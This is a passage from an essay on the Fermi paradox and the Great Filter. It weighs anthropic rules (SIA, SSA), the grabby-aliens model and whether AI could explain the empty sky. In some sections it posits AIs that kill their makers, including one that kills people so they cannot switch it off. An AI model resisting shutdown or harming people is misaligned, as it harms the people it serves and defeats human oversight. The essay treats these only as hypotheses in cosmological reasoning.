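The model above fixes the total size of the filter. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, start instead from civilisations that appear at random across the universe. A fraction q of them expand in all directions at a speed v, and no new civilisation can arise in the space they fill. If civilisations appear at a rate γ in empty space, the fraction of space that is still empty today is

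exp(−γ × q × v³ × s),

where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. The speed is cubed because the volume of a sphere grows as the cube of its radius.

The number of observers in our position is proportional to γ times that fraction. Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude for γ as equally likely over a huge range. Summing over all values of γ leaves a weight proportional to 1/(q × v³). SIA therefore divides the prior probability of each value of q by q, and the prior probability of each speed v by v³. Observers like us are most numerous when expansion is rare and slow, since both leave more empty space for us to appear in.

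They illustrate how strong this effect is with two lectures. One expert explains why very fast spaceflight is impossible, another who is equally convincing describes the vast powers of a mature civilisation, and you leave evenly divided between a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light and one of nine tenths. The faster speed is nine times the slower one, and nine cubed is 729, so SIA favours the slow speed by 729 to 1. You should now be about 99.9% sure of it, although neither expert has given you any further evidence about spacecraft.

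Dividing by q changes the estimate much less if you had already ruled out a tiny q. Suppose you thought that a civilisation like ours was equally likely to have any chance of spreading between 10% and 100%, for an average of 55%. SIA lowers the average to 39%. The shift in Xu's table is much larger, mostly because the table allows q to be as low as 10⁻¹⁰, which lets SIA amplify a small initial suspicion that nearly every civilisation fails.

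Olson and Ord show that civilisations choosing to stay at home can't account for the whole effect. Suppose q is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance of expanding given survival, and our beliefs about the two chances are independent. For each chance, SIA then divides the probability of each possible value by that value. The same applies to the chances of surviving any number of separate dangers, provided that every civilisation has to face them.

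A perfect survey of the sky that found no expanding civilisations would restore our original beliefs about v, because if civilisations expanded slowly, we should see many of them coming long before they arrived. It would not reverse SIA's effect on our beliefs about q. Only starting to spread through space ourselves would do that, and that evidence would come too late to be useful for the forecast.

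Olson and Ord suggest a test of SIA. If SIA is right, projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, which aims to send a probe at a fifth of the speed of light, should run into unexpected trouble. If much higher speeds turn out to be practical, that would discredit both SIA's prediction about speed and its pessimistic prediction about survival. But existing surveys have found no expanding civilisations, and the more such civilisations those surveys could have detected, the weaker SIA's prediction about speed becomes, which also weakens the test. Olson and Ord leave open how complete the surveys are.

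### Does a late filter follow from SIA?

Stuart Armstrong, who had at first endorsed Grace's argument, later objected that SIA raises the probability of worlds with many observers like us, which need not have late filters. He considered four equally likely worlds, two with early filters and two with late filters. In each pair, one world had one civilisation at our stage and the other had two. SIA makes the world with two civilisations twice as likely as the other in its pair, so the chance of a late filter stays at one half.

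Grace replied that for a world of any given size, SIA still favours a late filter. Armstrong's example avoids this only by making the early-filter worlds larger, and the same trick would cancel ordinary evidence. Suppose one urn holds balls with odd and even numbers and another holds only odd ones. Someone draws ball 17 from one of the urns. This should make you favour the odd-only urn, which was about twice as likely to produce it. You could cancel that by assuming that people draw twice as many balls from the mixed urn, but you would need a reason to assume it. Similarly, Armstrong would need a reason to expect the universe to be bigger if life is harder to start.

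Armstrong also imagined a world where life takes billions of years to develop everywhere and nothing ever filters it, so the galaxy is now full of civilisations that have all just reached our stage. SIA raises the probability of this world too. But if a late-filter world has the same number of civilisations like ours, SIA raises both probabilities by the same factor and leaves their relative odds unchanged. Such close timing across a galaxy would be a remarkable coincidence, so the late-filter world should remain much more likely. Armstrong himself expected a fuller analysis to find a minor increase in the chance of doom.

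Brian Tomasik objected in *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* that we know far more about ourselves than that we are at the middle stage. We also know the Earth's mass, its distance from the Sun and the history of its life. No other planet within any reasonable distance matches all of that, so only one planet could be ours, whether the galaxy has a million civilisations or only ours. The number of other civilisations would then be irrelevant.

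Tomasik later withdrew this. He had compared "the filter is early and you exist on Earth" with "the filter is late and you exist on Earth", but both assume that you exist on Earth, which is what needs explaining. Suppose there are four planets, including Earth, and life appears on only one of them if the filter is early and on all four if it is late. The chance that you exist on Earth is then 1/4 with an early filter and 1 with a late one. This is the same four-to-one shift towards a late filter that counting civilisations gives.

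Put this way, the argument looks more like ordinary reasoning from evidence than a special rule about observers, which is also the appeal of full non-indexical conditioning. But in a very large universe, there may be so many planets that someone is bound to have exactly your experiences even if life is rare. We should then expect such a person under both hypotheses, and the shift in probability disappears. Xu calls this approach self-undermining because it requires that you have no duplicates but also makes it overwhelmingly likely that you have many.

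### Simulated observers

The argument so far covers only observers who evolved on planets. An advanced civilisation might also run computer simulations of earlier civilisations, detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious and to see a world like ours. In his simulation argument, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours nearly always die out before they can run such simulations, those that survive hardly ever run a significant number of them, or we are almost certainly in a simulation ourselves.

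SIA strongly favours the last. In Xu's example, a civilisation that spreads between galaxies simulates a trillion times as many observers in our apparent position, per galaxy, as would exist in a universe full of young civilisations that all fail to spread. Other things being equal, SIA then makes the universe with simulations a trillion times as likely. Doubts about whether anyone would run such simulations, or whether computers can be conscious, count for little against such large numbers of observers, as Grace's argument has already shown.

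A universe with many simulations needs some civilisations that survive and spread, but not many. Once expanding civilisations hold nearly all the usable matter, making them more common adds few simulated observers. SIA therefore raises the estimate of p × q until there is roughly one expanding civilisation in each region that such a civilisation could fill, but it provides little information about how the remaining difficulty divides between p and q. Shulman and Bostrom had already made the same argument in 2012. Taken to its conclusion, SIA implies that we are probably simulated and no longer implies that civilisations outside the simulation face a large late filter.

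One reader of Xu's post thought that this answered the wrong question. If we assume we are not in a simulation, we no longer count the simulated observers, and Grace's argument applies in full. If we are in one, our prospects are also poor, because simulating a civilisation that fills the galaxy would take far more resources than simulating one at our stage. Whoever runs the simulation would probably stop it before we got that far.

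Both sides seem to have a point, but the reply still greatly weakens the distraction argument. If we are simulated, we will most likely end when someone switches the simulation off, and that gives little reason to move money from AI risk to an undiscovered weapon or disease. The late filter matters for planning only if we are not simulated, which SIA makes very improbable. Someone could still plan around that case because our choices would matter much more in it. But they would then be relying on the stakes, and could no longer claim that a late filter is probably ahead of us.

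### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA itself is a thought experiment by Bostrom. Physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, which the evidence supports equally. One theory implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother. Under SIA the philosopher is right, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely to be true.

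Shulman and Bostrom give a version closer to the Great Filter. Suppose intelligence evolves either on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if biologists found evidence that made the rare hypothesis a trillion trillion times as probable as the common one, someone using SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the rare hypothesis was false. No evidence biologists could realistically collect would change that person's mind.

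Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting this consequence, because SSA has equally strange ones. Suppose you are the first person ever created, and God will toss a fair coin tomorrow and create 999,999 more people only if it lands tails. Everyone who ever exists will have been in your position if the coin lands heads, but only one in a million will if it lands tails. Under SSA with a reference class that includes all of these people, you should therefore give odds of a million to one that a fair coin will land heads. In another of Carlsmith's cases, you see a boulder rolling towards a puppy and resolve to create huge numbers of people if it doesn't swerve, and under SSA you should then expect it to swerve.

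SIA also has a problem with infinity. If you give any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, SIA implies that you certainly live in one. Early and late filters would then both leave infinitely many civilisations at our stage, so counting them can't favour either. Olson and Ord instead count observers per unit of volume, which gives finite numbers. This is a natural choice, but it is an assumption that isn't part of SIA.

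These odd implications make SIA a poor basis for confident claims about physical dangers. They don't prove it false, since every proposed rule has some. Xu and Shulman don't endorse SIA either.

### What to believe without SIA

For someone who rejects SIA and includes only civilisations at our stage in the reference class, the empty sky is the only evidence for a late filter, and it is weak evidence. If the reference class also includes our descendants, the doomsday argument applies again and gives reason to expect a short future, even if the sky were full of other civilisations.

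The biological evidence also matters more without SIA. The observation selection effect guarantees only that each step needed to produce us happened once on Earth, not that it happened again or in species that aren't our ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look at clever animals that are only distantly related to us. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to reach food, without any training. So animal cleverness was probably not the improbable step. But nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, and no other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so p could still be extremely small.

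The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* uses a computer model of how civilisations arise and spread. Using SSA and a reference class of civilisations that have not begun to expand, it estimates about an 85% chance that no expanding civilisation will arise in the part of the universe that we could ever affect. The result depends heavily on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life.

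Xu and Shulman prefer something like Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, in which you make the choice that would have the best results, given that everyone in your position will choose the same way, instead of estimating which world you are probably in. For some purposes this cancels the shift towards a late filter, because SIA divides the probability of each value of q by q, but the value of a project that has value only if our descendants spread through space is proportional to q. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's model, the world most worth betting on for someone who wants to maximise total welfare is one where about 90% of civilisations like ours go on to expand.

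Most people who have thought about these rules are unsure which to use. On Shulman's numbers, the chance that nearly all civilisations destroy themselves is 50% with SIA (if we ignore simulations) and 6.25% without SIA. Someone who gave SIA a one in five chance of being the right rule, and weighted the two answers accordingly, would get 15%.

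## Why an expanding AI cannot explain the empty sky

Hanson ruled out unfriendly AI as the cause if something ahead of us stops nearly every civilisation from spreading. AI looks like an obvious candidate, since any species that invents computers might build a machine that kills it. But Hanson was describing disasters that would destroy our ability or inclination to make visible use of the resources in space, and he added in a parenthesis that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

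An AI that killed its makers and then took over other star systems would stop the makers from spreading, but it wouldn't leave the sky looking empty.

### Which disasters could be the filter

Grace turned this into a general test in November 2010, in *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*. A disaster can be part of the Great Filter only if it breaks the chain of events that leads from dead matter to colonised space. Several existential risks do not break it. A superintelligent AI would presumably be better than humans at colonising the stars, and so would human minds copied into computers and improved. A repressive world government could destroy much of what people value and still colonise space.

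Grace also excluded disasters that are too big, such as a collapse of the vacuum that destroys space, or the end of a simulation we all live in. If one of these had already stopped other civilisations in the observable universe, we wouldn't be here either.

Grace concluded that AI should rank lower relative to risks that could be part of the filter, which does not mean AI is unlikely to kill us. Learning that the total filter is large is a reason to raise your estimate of those risks, but not of the risk from AI. The self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours worlds with many civilisations like ours, also raises the estimates only for risks that could be filters.

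In *Beware Future Filters*, published a day earlier, Hanson credited Grace with the point and explained why it puzzled him. He trusted estimates that scale up from past wars and plagues, and these make it look very unlikely that anything will kill everyone. A large late filter would therefore have to be something that can go badly wrong in the future even though nothing similar has gone wrong on a smaller scale. The argument rules out AI as the answer, though many of his readers would say it fits this description.

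For the same reason, he ruled out a drift in our descendants' values and fast-spreading "grey goo" (swarms of tiny self-copying machines). That left slow-spreading grey goo, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, nuclear war, a totalitarian regime that ends growth, hostile aliens, and anything missing from the list. None of these seemed likely to him. To explain the empty sky, most would also have to stop other primates or mammals from evolving intelligence again.

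### Two beliefs that pull against each other

Let M be the number of civilisations that have reached our stage close enough for us to see what became of them. Let u be the chance that such a civilisation produces an expanding AI. The chance that we would see no expanding AI anywhere is

(1 − u)ᴹ,

which is close to exp(−M × u) when u is small. If M × u is 1, we have a 37% chance of seeing nothing. If it is 10, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Since we do see nothing, M × u is probably no more than a few, so at least one of the two numbers must be small.

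Lewis pointed out this tension in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* and again in a 2015 repost, *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. A filter ahead of us means that M is large and u is therefore tiny, so a large u would mean that M is small and the filter is mostly behind us.

Lewis took the empty sky to be substantial evidence that AI accounts for a smaller share of existential risk than people thought. Two years later, Stuart Armstrong resolved the same tension the other way in a short post, *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*. He argued that a civilisation with AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must come before AI. If AI is easy to build, we might have built it already or be about to, so the filter must be behind us.

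Someone who is sure that civilisations are common can therefore use the visibility argument to dismiss AI, while someone who is sure that expanding AIs are easy to build can use it to dismiss the late filter. The claim that AI is hard was easier to believe in 2014 than it is at the end of 2026. If we are close to building an AI that can spread through space, a late filter has very little time left to act, and it has to stop almost every civilisation in that time.

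One reader of Armstrong's post suggested that some danger strikes species just before they develop AI. Another replied that different civilisations would invent things in different orders, so the deadly technology would have to be one they all reach immediately before superintelligence.

Other readers disputed the word "easily". One thought that if there is a Great Filter, something surprising must happen somewhere, so we should consider even explanations that sound unlikely, such as a mistake in our astrophysics. Another doubted that anything that copies itself could survive the trip between stars. A defender of the premise cited a calculation that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send 40 probes to each galaxy we could ever reach. The sceptic replied that humanity would take about 15 billion years to use that much energy at present rates, and that nobody has seen the enormous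 structures needed to collect it.

Few people who worried about AI seem to have relied on the Fermi paradox. A commenter on Lewis's post searched for writers who did and mostly found others refuting them. Another reported that people around the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk, had always thought that unfriendly AI made the paradox harder to explain. The visibility argument therefore removes a reason for concern that few of them seem to have had. Whether it should also make them less concerned depends on how common civilisations are.

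### How far the empty sky should move us

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 70% chance that civilisations are rare, with only ours in view, and a 30% chance that they are common, with a million in view. Before looking at the sky, we give u a 45% chance of being 0.5, a 45% chance of being 0.01 and a 10% chance of being one in a billion, whether civilisations are rare or common. For now, assume that only AIs ever expand.

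If civilisations are rare, the sky will be empty whatever u is, but if they are common, it will be empty only if u is one in a billion. Even with u at 0.01, the chance that a million civilisations all fail to produce an expanding AI is about 1 in 10⁴³⁶⁵. We can therefore rule out the two combinations in which civilisations are common and u is 0.5 or 0.01. Each had a probability of 13.5%, so the remaining combinations add up to 73%, and we divide each of their probabilities by that total.

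The table compares this result with the results for someone who was certain from the start that civilisations are common and for someone who uses SIA. SIA gives the world where civilisations are common a million times as much weight, because that world has a million times as many civilisations like ours.

| Chance that a civilisation produces an expanding AI (u) | Before looking | After seeing an empty sky | The same, if certain that civilisations are common | The same, with SIA |
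| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 45% | 43% | 0% | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 45% | 43% | 0% | 0.001% |
| One in a billion | 10% | 14% | 100% | 99.998% |

Without SIA, the empty sky hardly changes the estimate of u. The probability of the most dangerous value falls from 45% to 43%, and the average falls from 23% to 22%. The empty sky mainly lowers the probability that civilisations are common, from 30% to 4%.

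No choice of values for u would make the effect much bigger. The probability of an empty sky is at least 70% whatever the value of u, because there is a 70% chance that civilisations are rare. Seeing an empty sky therefore can't favour one value over another by a factor of more than 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

With SIA, the average of u falls to about 1 in 190,000, and an expanding AI is no longer worth worrying about. The distraction argument depends on this result. A commenter on Lewis's post pointed out in 2012 that Hanson's version depends on SIA. You could also reach the result by being very confident for some other reason that civilisations are common, but 90% confidence would not be enough. Someone who started out that sure would still end up giving the most dangerous value a probability of 24%.

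If you give SIA a one in five chance of being the right rule and weight the two answers accordingly, the estimate falls from 45% to about 35%. That is a meaningful reduction, but hardly enough to stop counting AI among the existential threats. This calculation also ignores simulated observers, who would far outnumber the million civilisations in the common world.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that nothing else expands. Suppose each civilisation that avoids an expanding AI has a one in a thousand chance of spreading through space itself. A million such civilisations would almost certainly include some that did, so an empty sky would rule out the common world whatever u was, and the three values would keep their original probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. The empty sky is evidence against dangerous AI only to the extent that something else might stop every civilisation that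 survives AI from expanding. Even a slight suspicion that such an obstacle exists has only a slight effect unless one assumes SIA, which would magnify it.

### Expansion too fast to see

Another reply to the visibility argument is that there may be many expanding AIs that we can't see yet. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* imagined an AI that spreads at 99.9% of the speed of light. It would cross our galaxy, about 100,000 light years wide, and arrive only a century after its own light. The commenter guessed that a civilisation takes less than 200 years to go from being detectable across interstellar space to building such an AI. Observers would then have very little time to see the AI approaching.

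We can work out how much speed would hide in a simple case. Assume that space is flat and isn't expanding, and that AIs start to spread at places and times scattered evenly at random. We can now see an AI that started T years ago if it started within a distance c × T, where c is the speed of light. If it spreads at speed v, it has already reached us if it started within v × T. Volume grows as the cube of distance, so out of all the AIs whose light has reached us, the share that we can see but that haven't arrived is

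1 − (v/c)³.

The share does not depend on T, so it is the same for our whole past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. It is 87.5% at half the speed of light, 27% at 0.9c and only 3% at 0.99c.

The commenter was therefore right that fast AIs are rarely visible. But at 0.99c, 97% of the AIs that started in our past light cone would already have reached us, and we would still need to explain why we had not been overrun. Suppose we expect ten AIs to have started in our past light cone. If they spread at half the speed of light, there is a 29% chance that none has arrived and, if none has, about a 1 in 6,300 chance that none is visible. At 0.99c, there is only about a 1 in 16,000 chance that none has arrived, but if none has, there is a 74% chance that none is visible. At either speed, the chance that a given place is unoccupied and has an empty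 sky is 1 in 22,000.

An AI's speed helps explain the empty sky only if we can't count our own survival as evidence. There is some reason not to count it, since if an AI had arrived long ago, there would be no humans to notice. The commenter argued that a random young civilisation would see an empty sky however common life was. A critic in the thread replied that if AIs regularly fill space at nearly the speed of light, few new civilisations can arise after the first ones have spread, so most civilisations that see an empty sky should live much earlier in the history of the universe than we do. The commenter accepted that this was worrying, but wondered whether we really are late.

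The reply also applies equally to any civilisation that expands quickly. As the commenter observed, every civilisation could survive its intelligence explosion and we would still see nothing. So even if fast expansion does hide AIs from us, that gives us no reason to think AIs kill most civilisations.

*AI x-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2023) discusses expansion faster than light, but even that would not solve the problem. Nobody could see the disaster coming, but we would probably have to be the first civilisation anywhere to get this far. In an extremely large universe, that would itself require an implausibly strong filter before our stage.

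### The grabby-aliens model

Humanity may have appeared early in the history of the universe, and *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) builds a model of the universe around that idea. It defines a "grabby" civilisation as one that expands at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and keeps that space unless another grabby civilisation takes it. Civilisations like ours can't arise inside that space, or would at least notice that they were in it.

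Hanson and colleagues think we are early because of the hard-steps model, in which a planet's chance of producing a civilisation grows as tⁿ, where t is how long the planet stays habitable and n is the number of hard steps. With six hard steps, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce one. About 95% of stars will outlive the Sun, some by a factor of roughly 2,000. We would therefore expect nearly all civilisations to appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% should come after us, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

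Grabby civilisations would explain this by setting a deadline. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have evolved before they filled the universe. Another possible explanation is that planets around small stars are uninhabitable, for example because of flares or because one side always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life has to follow a path much like Earth's. Many planets seem to be covered in ocean, where most of these problems would matter little.

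The model needs only three numbers. The power n comes from the timing of events in Earth's history, adjusted for a whole galaxy. The rate at which grabby civilisations appear comes from today's date, assuming today is a typical time for one to begin. This estimate doesn't require humans to become grabby, just as you can guess a planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump there without actually jumping.

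The third number, the speed of expansion, comes from the empty sky. In the simulations, grabby civilisations control a third to a half of the universe at the times when new ones typically appear. If they spread slowly, we should see several of these regions, many of them far larger in the sky than the full Moon. Since we don't, Hanson and colleagues conclude that speeds below about a third of the speed of light are very unlikely, and that the real speed is probably more than half. (In the simple calculation above, 96% of the AIs in our past light cone would be visible but not yet here at a third of the speed of light.)

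*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) estimates that expanding, or "grabby", civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. In *Once we can see them, it's too late* (2021), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes each civilisation as a sphere growing at nearly the speed of light. We could detect it only between the arrival of the light from its edge and the arrival of the edge itself, which is a tiny part of cosmic history.

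The grabby aliens model works the same way whoever is expanding. Hanson and colleagues expect competition to favour whatever spreads, and they consider individual motives mostly irrelevant. A paperclip maximiser that had killed its makers would count as grabby. Under the model, expanding AIs could therefore exist in large numbers even though we have not seen any.

It doesn't turn them into the Great Filter, though. There is still only about one grabby civilisation per million galaxies, and something has to explain why there are so few. Let R be the number of civilisations like ours for each one that becomes grabby. If half of all civilisations at our stage produce an expanding AI, R can't be more than 2, so civilisations like ours must be almost as rare as grabby ones and the filter is early. If R is enormous, civilisations like ours may be common, but nearly all of them fail to expand, so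 something other than an expanding AI must stop them. This is Lewis's dilemma applied to a universe where we can't see most of the expansion.

With six hard steps, R would have to exceed 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy. If civilisations last a million years, R would have to exceed ten million for us to expect one there now. When one of the four researchers asked people on Twitter about humanity's prospects, the median answer corresponded to an R of about 2.5. Anyone who agrees with that answer should expect the galaxy to have been empty before us. However, SIA favours a larger R.

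The model also doesn't fully explain why we haven't been overrun. Aaronson notes that if these spheres are coming, there will probably be trillions of times as many conscious experiences inside them as outside, so it is strange to find ourselves outside. Hanson takes as given that we are humans on a planet like Earth and tries to explain everything else from there. People who think our position needs explaining will be less satisfied.

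We also might not recognise a grabby civilisation if we saw one. Hanson and colleagues consider the possibility that such civilisations change the space they occupy only subtly. The empty sky would then no longer show that expansion is fast, and astronomers might find the civilisations' borders as faint circular arcs. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) goes further and suggests that machines would normally spread without using enough energy to be visible from other galaxies. On this view, we can rule out civilisations that use most of a galaxy's starlight but not machines spreading quietly, so we should also look for faint signals and artefacts, for example on the Moon. This weakens the inference from an empty sky, but as with speed, we would still need to explain why the machines had left the Earth alone.

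### Cook's replication

Tristan Cook rebuilt the model in 2022 for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Using the self-sampling assumption (SSA), he arrived at the 85% chance, mentioned earlier, that no expanding civilisation will arise in any region we could ever affect. Hanson and colleagues had implicitly used the same assumption but reached the opposite conclusion.

The disagreement is about whether we are really early. Hanson and colleagues assume many hard steps and show that, if planets can stay habitable for a very long time, we arrived surprisingly early. Cook treats both the number of hard steps and the longest habitable lifetime as uncertain. Our early arrival, around a star like the Sun, is then evidence that planets don't stay habitable that long or that there are fewer hard steps. Either would make us much less unusual, and we would no longer need a deadline to explain when we arrived.

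Cook's calculations show only a weak deadline effect. In one example, about 5,200 grabby civilisations have appeared by the time the universe is 20 billion years old, enough to cut off most later life. A neighbouring case, with an expected 0.4 grabby civilisations by then, fits our position 10,000 times better.

Cook also thinks Hanson and colleagues compare us with two different groups. They estimate the number of hard steps from the roughly 1.1 billion habitable years Earth has left, which in effect compares us with observers on planets that last about as long as ours. But they infer the birth rate of grabby civilisations from today's date by comparing us with all civilisations. If we compare ourselves only with observers on planets like ours, there may well be many hard steps, but we aren't especially early, because stars will stop forming within about 50 billion years and all life on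 such planets will have appeared by then. If we compare ourselves with all civilisations, our date is evidence against the combination of many hard steps and long-lived planets that would make us early.

In a later exchange with Hanson, Cook stood by this objection but accepted other reasons to expect many hard steps, such as how difficult particular stages of evolution look. If we knew that planets around small stars could support advanced life, even SSA would make grabby civilisations likely, because we would then be early.

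With SIA, Cook becomes almost certain that grabby civilisations exist. In the single simulated world that best fits our position, about 2.5% of civilisations at our stage become grabby. About 7,000 of them arise in a volume the size of the observable universe, and they already control 22% of it. The chance that light from any of them will first reach us in the next hundred years is about one in twenty million.

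Cook explicitly allows for an AI that destroys the civilisation that built it and then becomes grabby itself, so the 2.5% covers such AIs as well as civilisations that survive and expand. But the model assumes that at least 1% of civilisations at our stage become grabby in one of these two ways, so it can't be used to test for a late filter that stops all but one in a million.

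## AI failures that would leave nothing to see

The visibility argument rules out only AIs that spread. An AI could destroy the civilisation that built it and then break down, or keep running without leaving its home planet. Astronomers elsewhere would see nothing.

Such failures can explain the empty sky only if they happen in almost every civilisation. One AI that expands, or one civilisation that survives its AI and expands, could be enough to disprove the explanation.

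### Garrett's estimate

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposed that AI destroys nearly all technical civilisations before they can settle a second planet. AI depends mainly on data and computing power, so it can improve quickly. Superintelligence might arrive within decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take centuries. Until a species has such a settlement, a single disaster can kill all of it. Garrett assumes that other civilisations arise in the Milky Way, that they all develop AI early in their technical history, and that their space travel lags behind their AI, as ours does.

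On these assumptions, a typical civilisation sends out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. Garrett puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation. The astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 a year, and optimistic guesses for the factors covering life, intelligence and technology multiply to another 0.1. One new civilisation then appears per century, and the number sending signals at any moment is

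N = 0.01 × L,

which is one or two. Radio telescopes that look at a small patch of sky at a time would probably miss them.

This explains why we detect no signals, but not why we see no colonists. One civilisation per century for ten billion years makes 100 million civilisations in our galaxy. All but about 20,000 of them would be more than 2 million years old, long enough for fast probes to have spread through the galaxy. If one civilisation in a thousand had escaped destruction, 100,000 would have had the chance to expand. For there to be even a 37% chance that none of the 100 million produced anything that spread through the galaxy, each one's chance of doing so could be no more than about 1 in 100 million.

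Garrett acknowledges that biologists' guesses for how likely life and intelligence are to arise are many orders of magnitude lower than his. If the last three factors multiply to 10⁻⁹ instead of 0.1, the galaxy has had about one civilisation in its whole history, and we don't need AI to explain why it is quiet.

Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that even if biological civilisations last only 100 to 200 years, we should be able to detect the machines that replaced them. Garrett agrees that such machines would be well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy, and takes their absence as further evidence that something stops civilisations within a few centuries. But if a superintelligence stops them, we still need to explain its absence.

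A year later, Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, offered an explanation in which civilisations survive. We can detect one only while it uses technology that we would recognise. If technology grows at an exponential rate α, and improves by a factor of F between becoming detectable and becoming unrecognisable, this period lasts

ln(F) / α.

If F is a million, the detectable period lasts about 2,000 years if technology doubles in power every century, 100 years if it doubles every five years, and 20 years if it doubles every year. A period of 100 to 200 years again gives one or two detectable civilisations, although this time huge numbers of old ones could also exist. We therefore can't tell from radio silence whether AI kills civilisations or just changes their equipment.

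### Bailey's process of elimination

In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) considers AI a good candidate after ruling out the alternatives. Bailey thinks the filter has to act too fast for a species to adapt, whereas climate change is slow enough for an intelligent species to respond. Bailey also argues that nuclear weapons are hard to build and that we have survived them so far. The origin of life is unlikely to be the filter because Bailey takes the Earth to be typical.

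Bailey's argument against an early filter assumes that Earth is typical. The observation selection effect undermines this assumption, so the argument can't rule out an early filter.

Bailey also draws on two of Bostrom's ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. Together they suggest that a highly capable AI might compete with its makers whatever they built it for, but also that it would keep expanding. Bailey speculates that the filter might be AIs moving through the cosmos and killing any biological rivals that reveal themselves, which is hard to reconcile with our seeing no sign of alien activity. If AI is the filter, something has to stop it from seeking the resources of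 other stars.

### Wars that destroy the AI too

In one of Garrett's scenarios, the disaster comes before superintelligence. Rival groups build AI into their weapons, the machines make decisions faster than people can follow, and a conflict escalates into global nuclear war. If AI at that stage still depends on people to run its power stations and factories, it stops working when they die, and nothing is left that could expand.

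But this would have to happen nearly everywhere. A species with a single government might never have an arms race, and another might never build nuclear weapons. Survivors could also rebuild and expand later. Garrett expects AI to be a key tool for settling other planets, so a civilisation that avoided war for long enough might use it to escape the danger.

In Garrett's other scenario, a superintelligence kills its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus, because it regards their use of energy and space as a nuisance. Garrett hopes that settlements on several planets would protect against this. A commenter on the 2024 Centauri Dreams article replied that superintelligent machines would reach a colony before the settlers because machines can withstand greater acceleration. If so, the AI can travel through space, and we need a reason why it would stay in its own solar system.

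### Goals with limits

An AI might stop expanding because it has no use for anything further away. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, a LessWrong post, attributes a related idea to the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio, who suggested that machines might not follow the laws of evolution and so might have no tendency to expand. The post objects that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers is unlikely to stay on its home planet afterwards.

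The objection does not apply to every dangerous AI. Suppose someone builds an AI whose only goal is to keep a data centre running without interruption for the next five years. Killing people would help, because they might switch it off, but it would have no reason to send anything to other stars. The nearest is more than four light years away, so nothing sent there could return a benefit in less than eight years. The AI could kill everyone, reach its deadline and go idle without ever spreading to other stars.

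More resources help with most goals, but only if they arrive in time and are worth the effort of fetching. Distant stars are most clearly useless to an AI whose goal has a deadline. Limiting the goal to one place is a less reliable way to make them useless, because an AI that has to protect one building for as long as possible may still benefit from deflecting asteroids and watching for rivals in other solar systems.

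It is much harder to see why every dangerous AI would have a deadline. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, some AIs will have limited goals and others won't. If a limited AI does no harm, its makers are also free to build another without the limit. If each of Garrett's 100 million civilisations built one AI, and 99.9% had goals that kept them at home, the other 100,000 would still have a reason to expand.

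### Goals that fall apart

*AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, another LessWrong post, suggests that AIs destroy themselves along with their makers. An AI's goal might contradict itself, change whenever the AI examines it, or stop making sense as the AI learns more about the world. For example, an AI built to protect people's souls might conclude that there are no souls.

Most AIs with such faults would crash. But developers would keep trying to make them more stable, and might in the process build one stable enough to become very powerful but still unstable enough to destroy everything, including itself. The post argues that this could happen to any civilisation, however peaceful, because AI is a natural step in technical progress and is hard to get right.

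One commenter replied that an AI could launch simple self-copying probes before it broke down, and that these would carry on without it because they had no complicated goals to go wrong. Some of the AI's makers might also survive and settle the galaxy themselves. The post's author answered that an increasingly unstable AI would get destructive weapons long before it could build interstellar probes, and that probes clever enough to settle other stars might develop the same fault.

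The commenter also found it implausible that 100,000 AIs would all fail in the same way, while the author would not have been too surprised. For this to be as likely as not, each AI's chance of launching successful probes would have to be about 1 in 144,000. A programming fault is unlikely to prevent success so consistently, unless something about intelligence makes the fault unavoidable. The author pointed to humans as proof that a mind with serious flaws can still gain power. But humans, despite their inconsistent goals, have spread across a whole planet without destroying themselves so far.

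### Machines that stop when their makers die out

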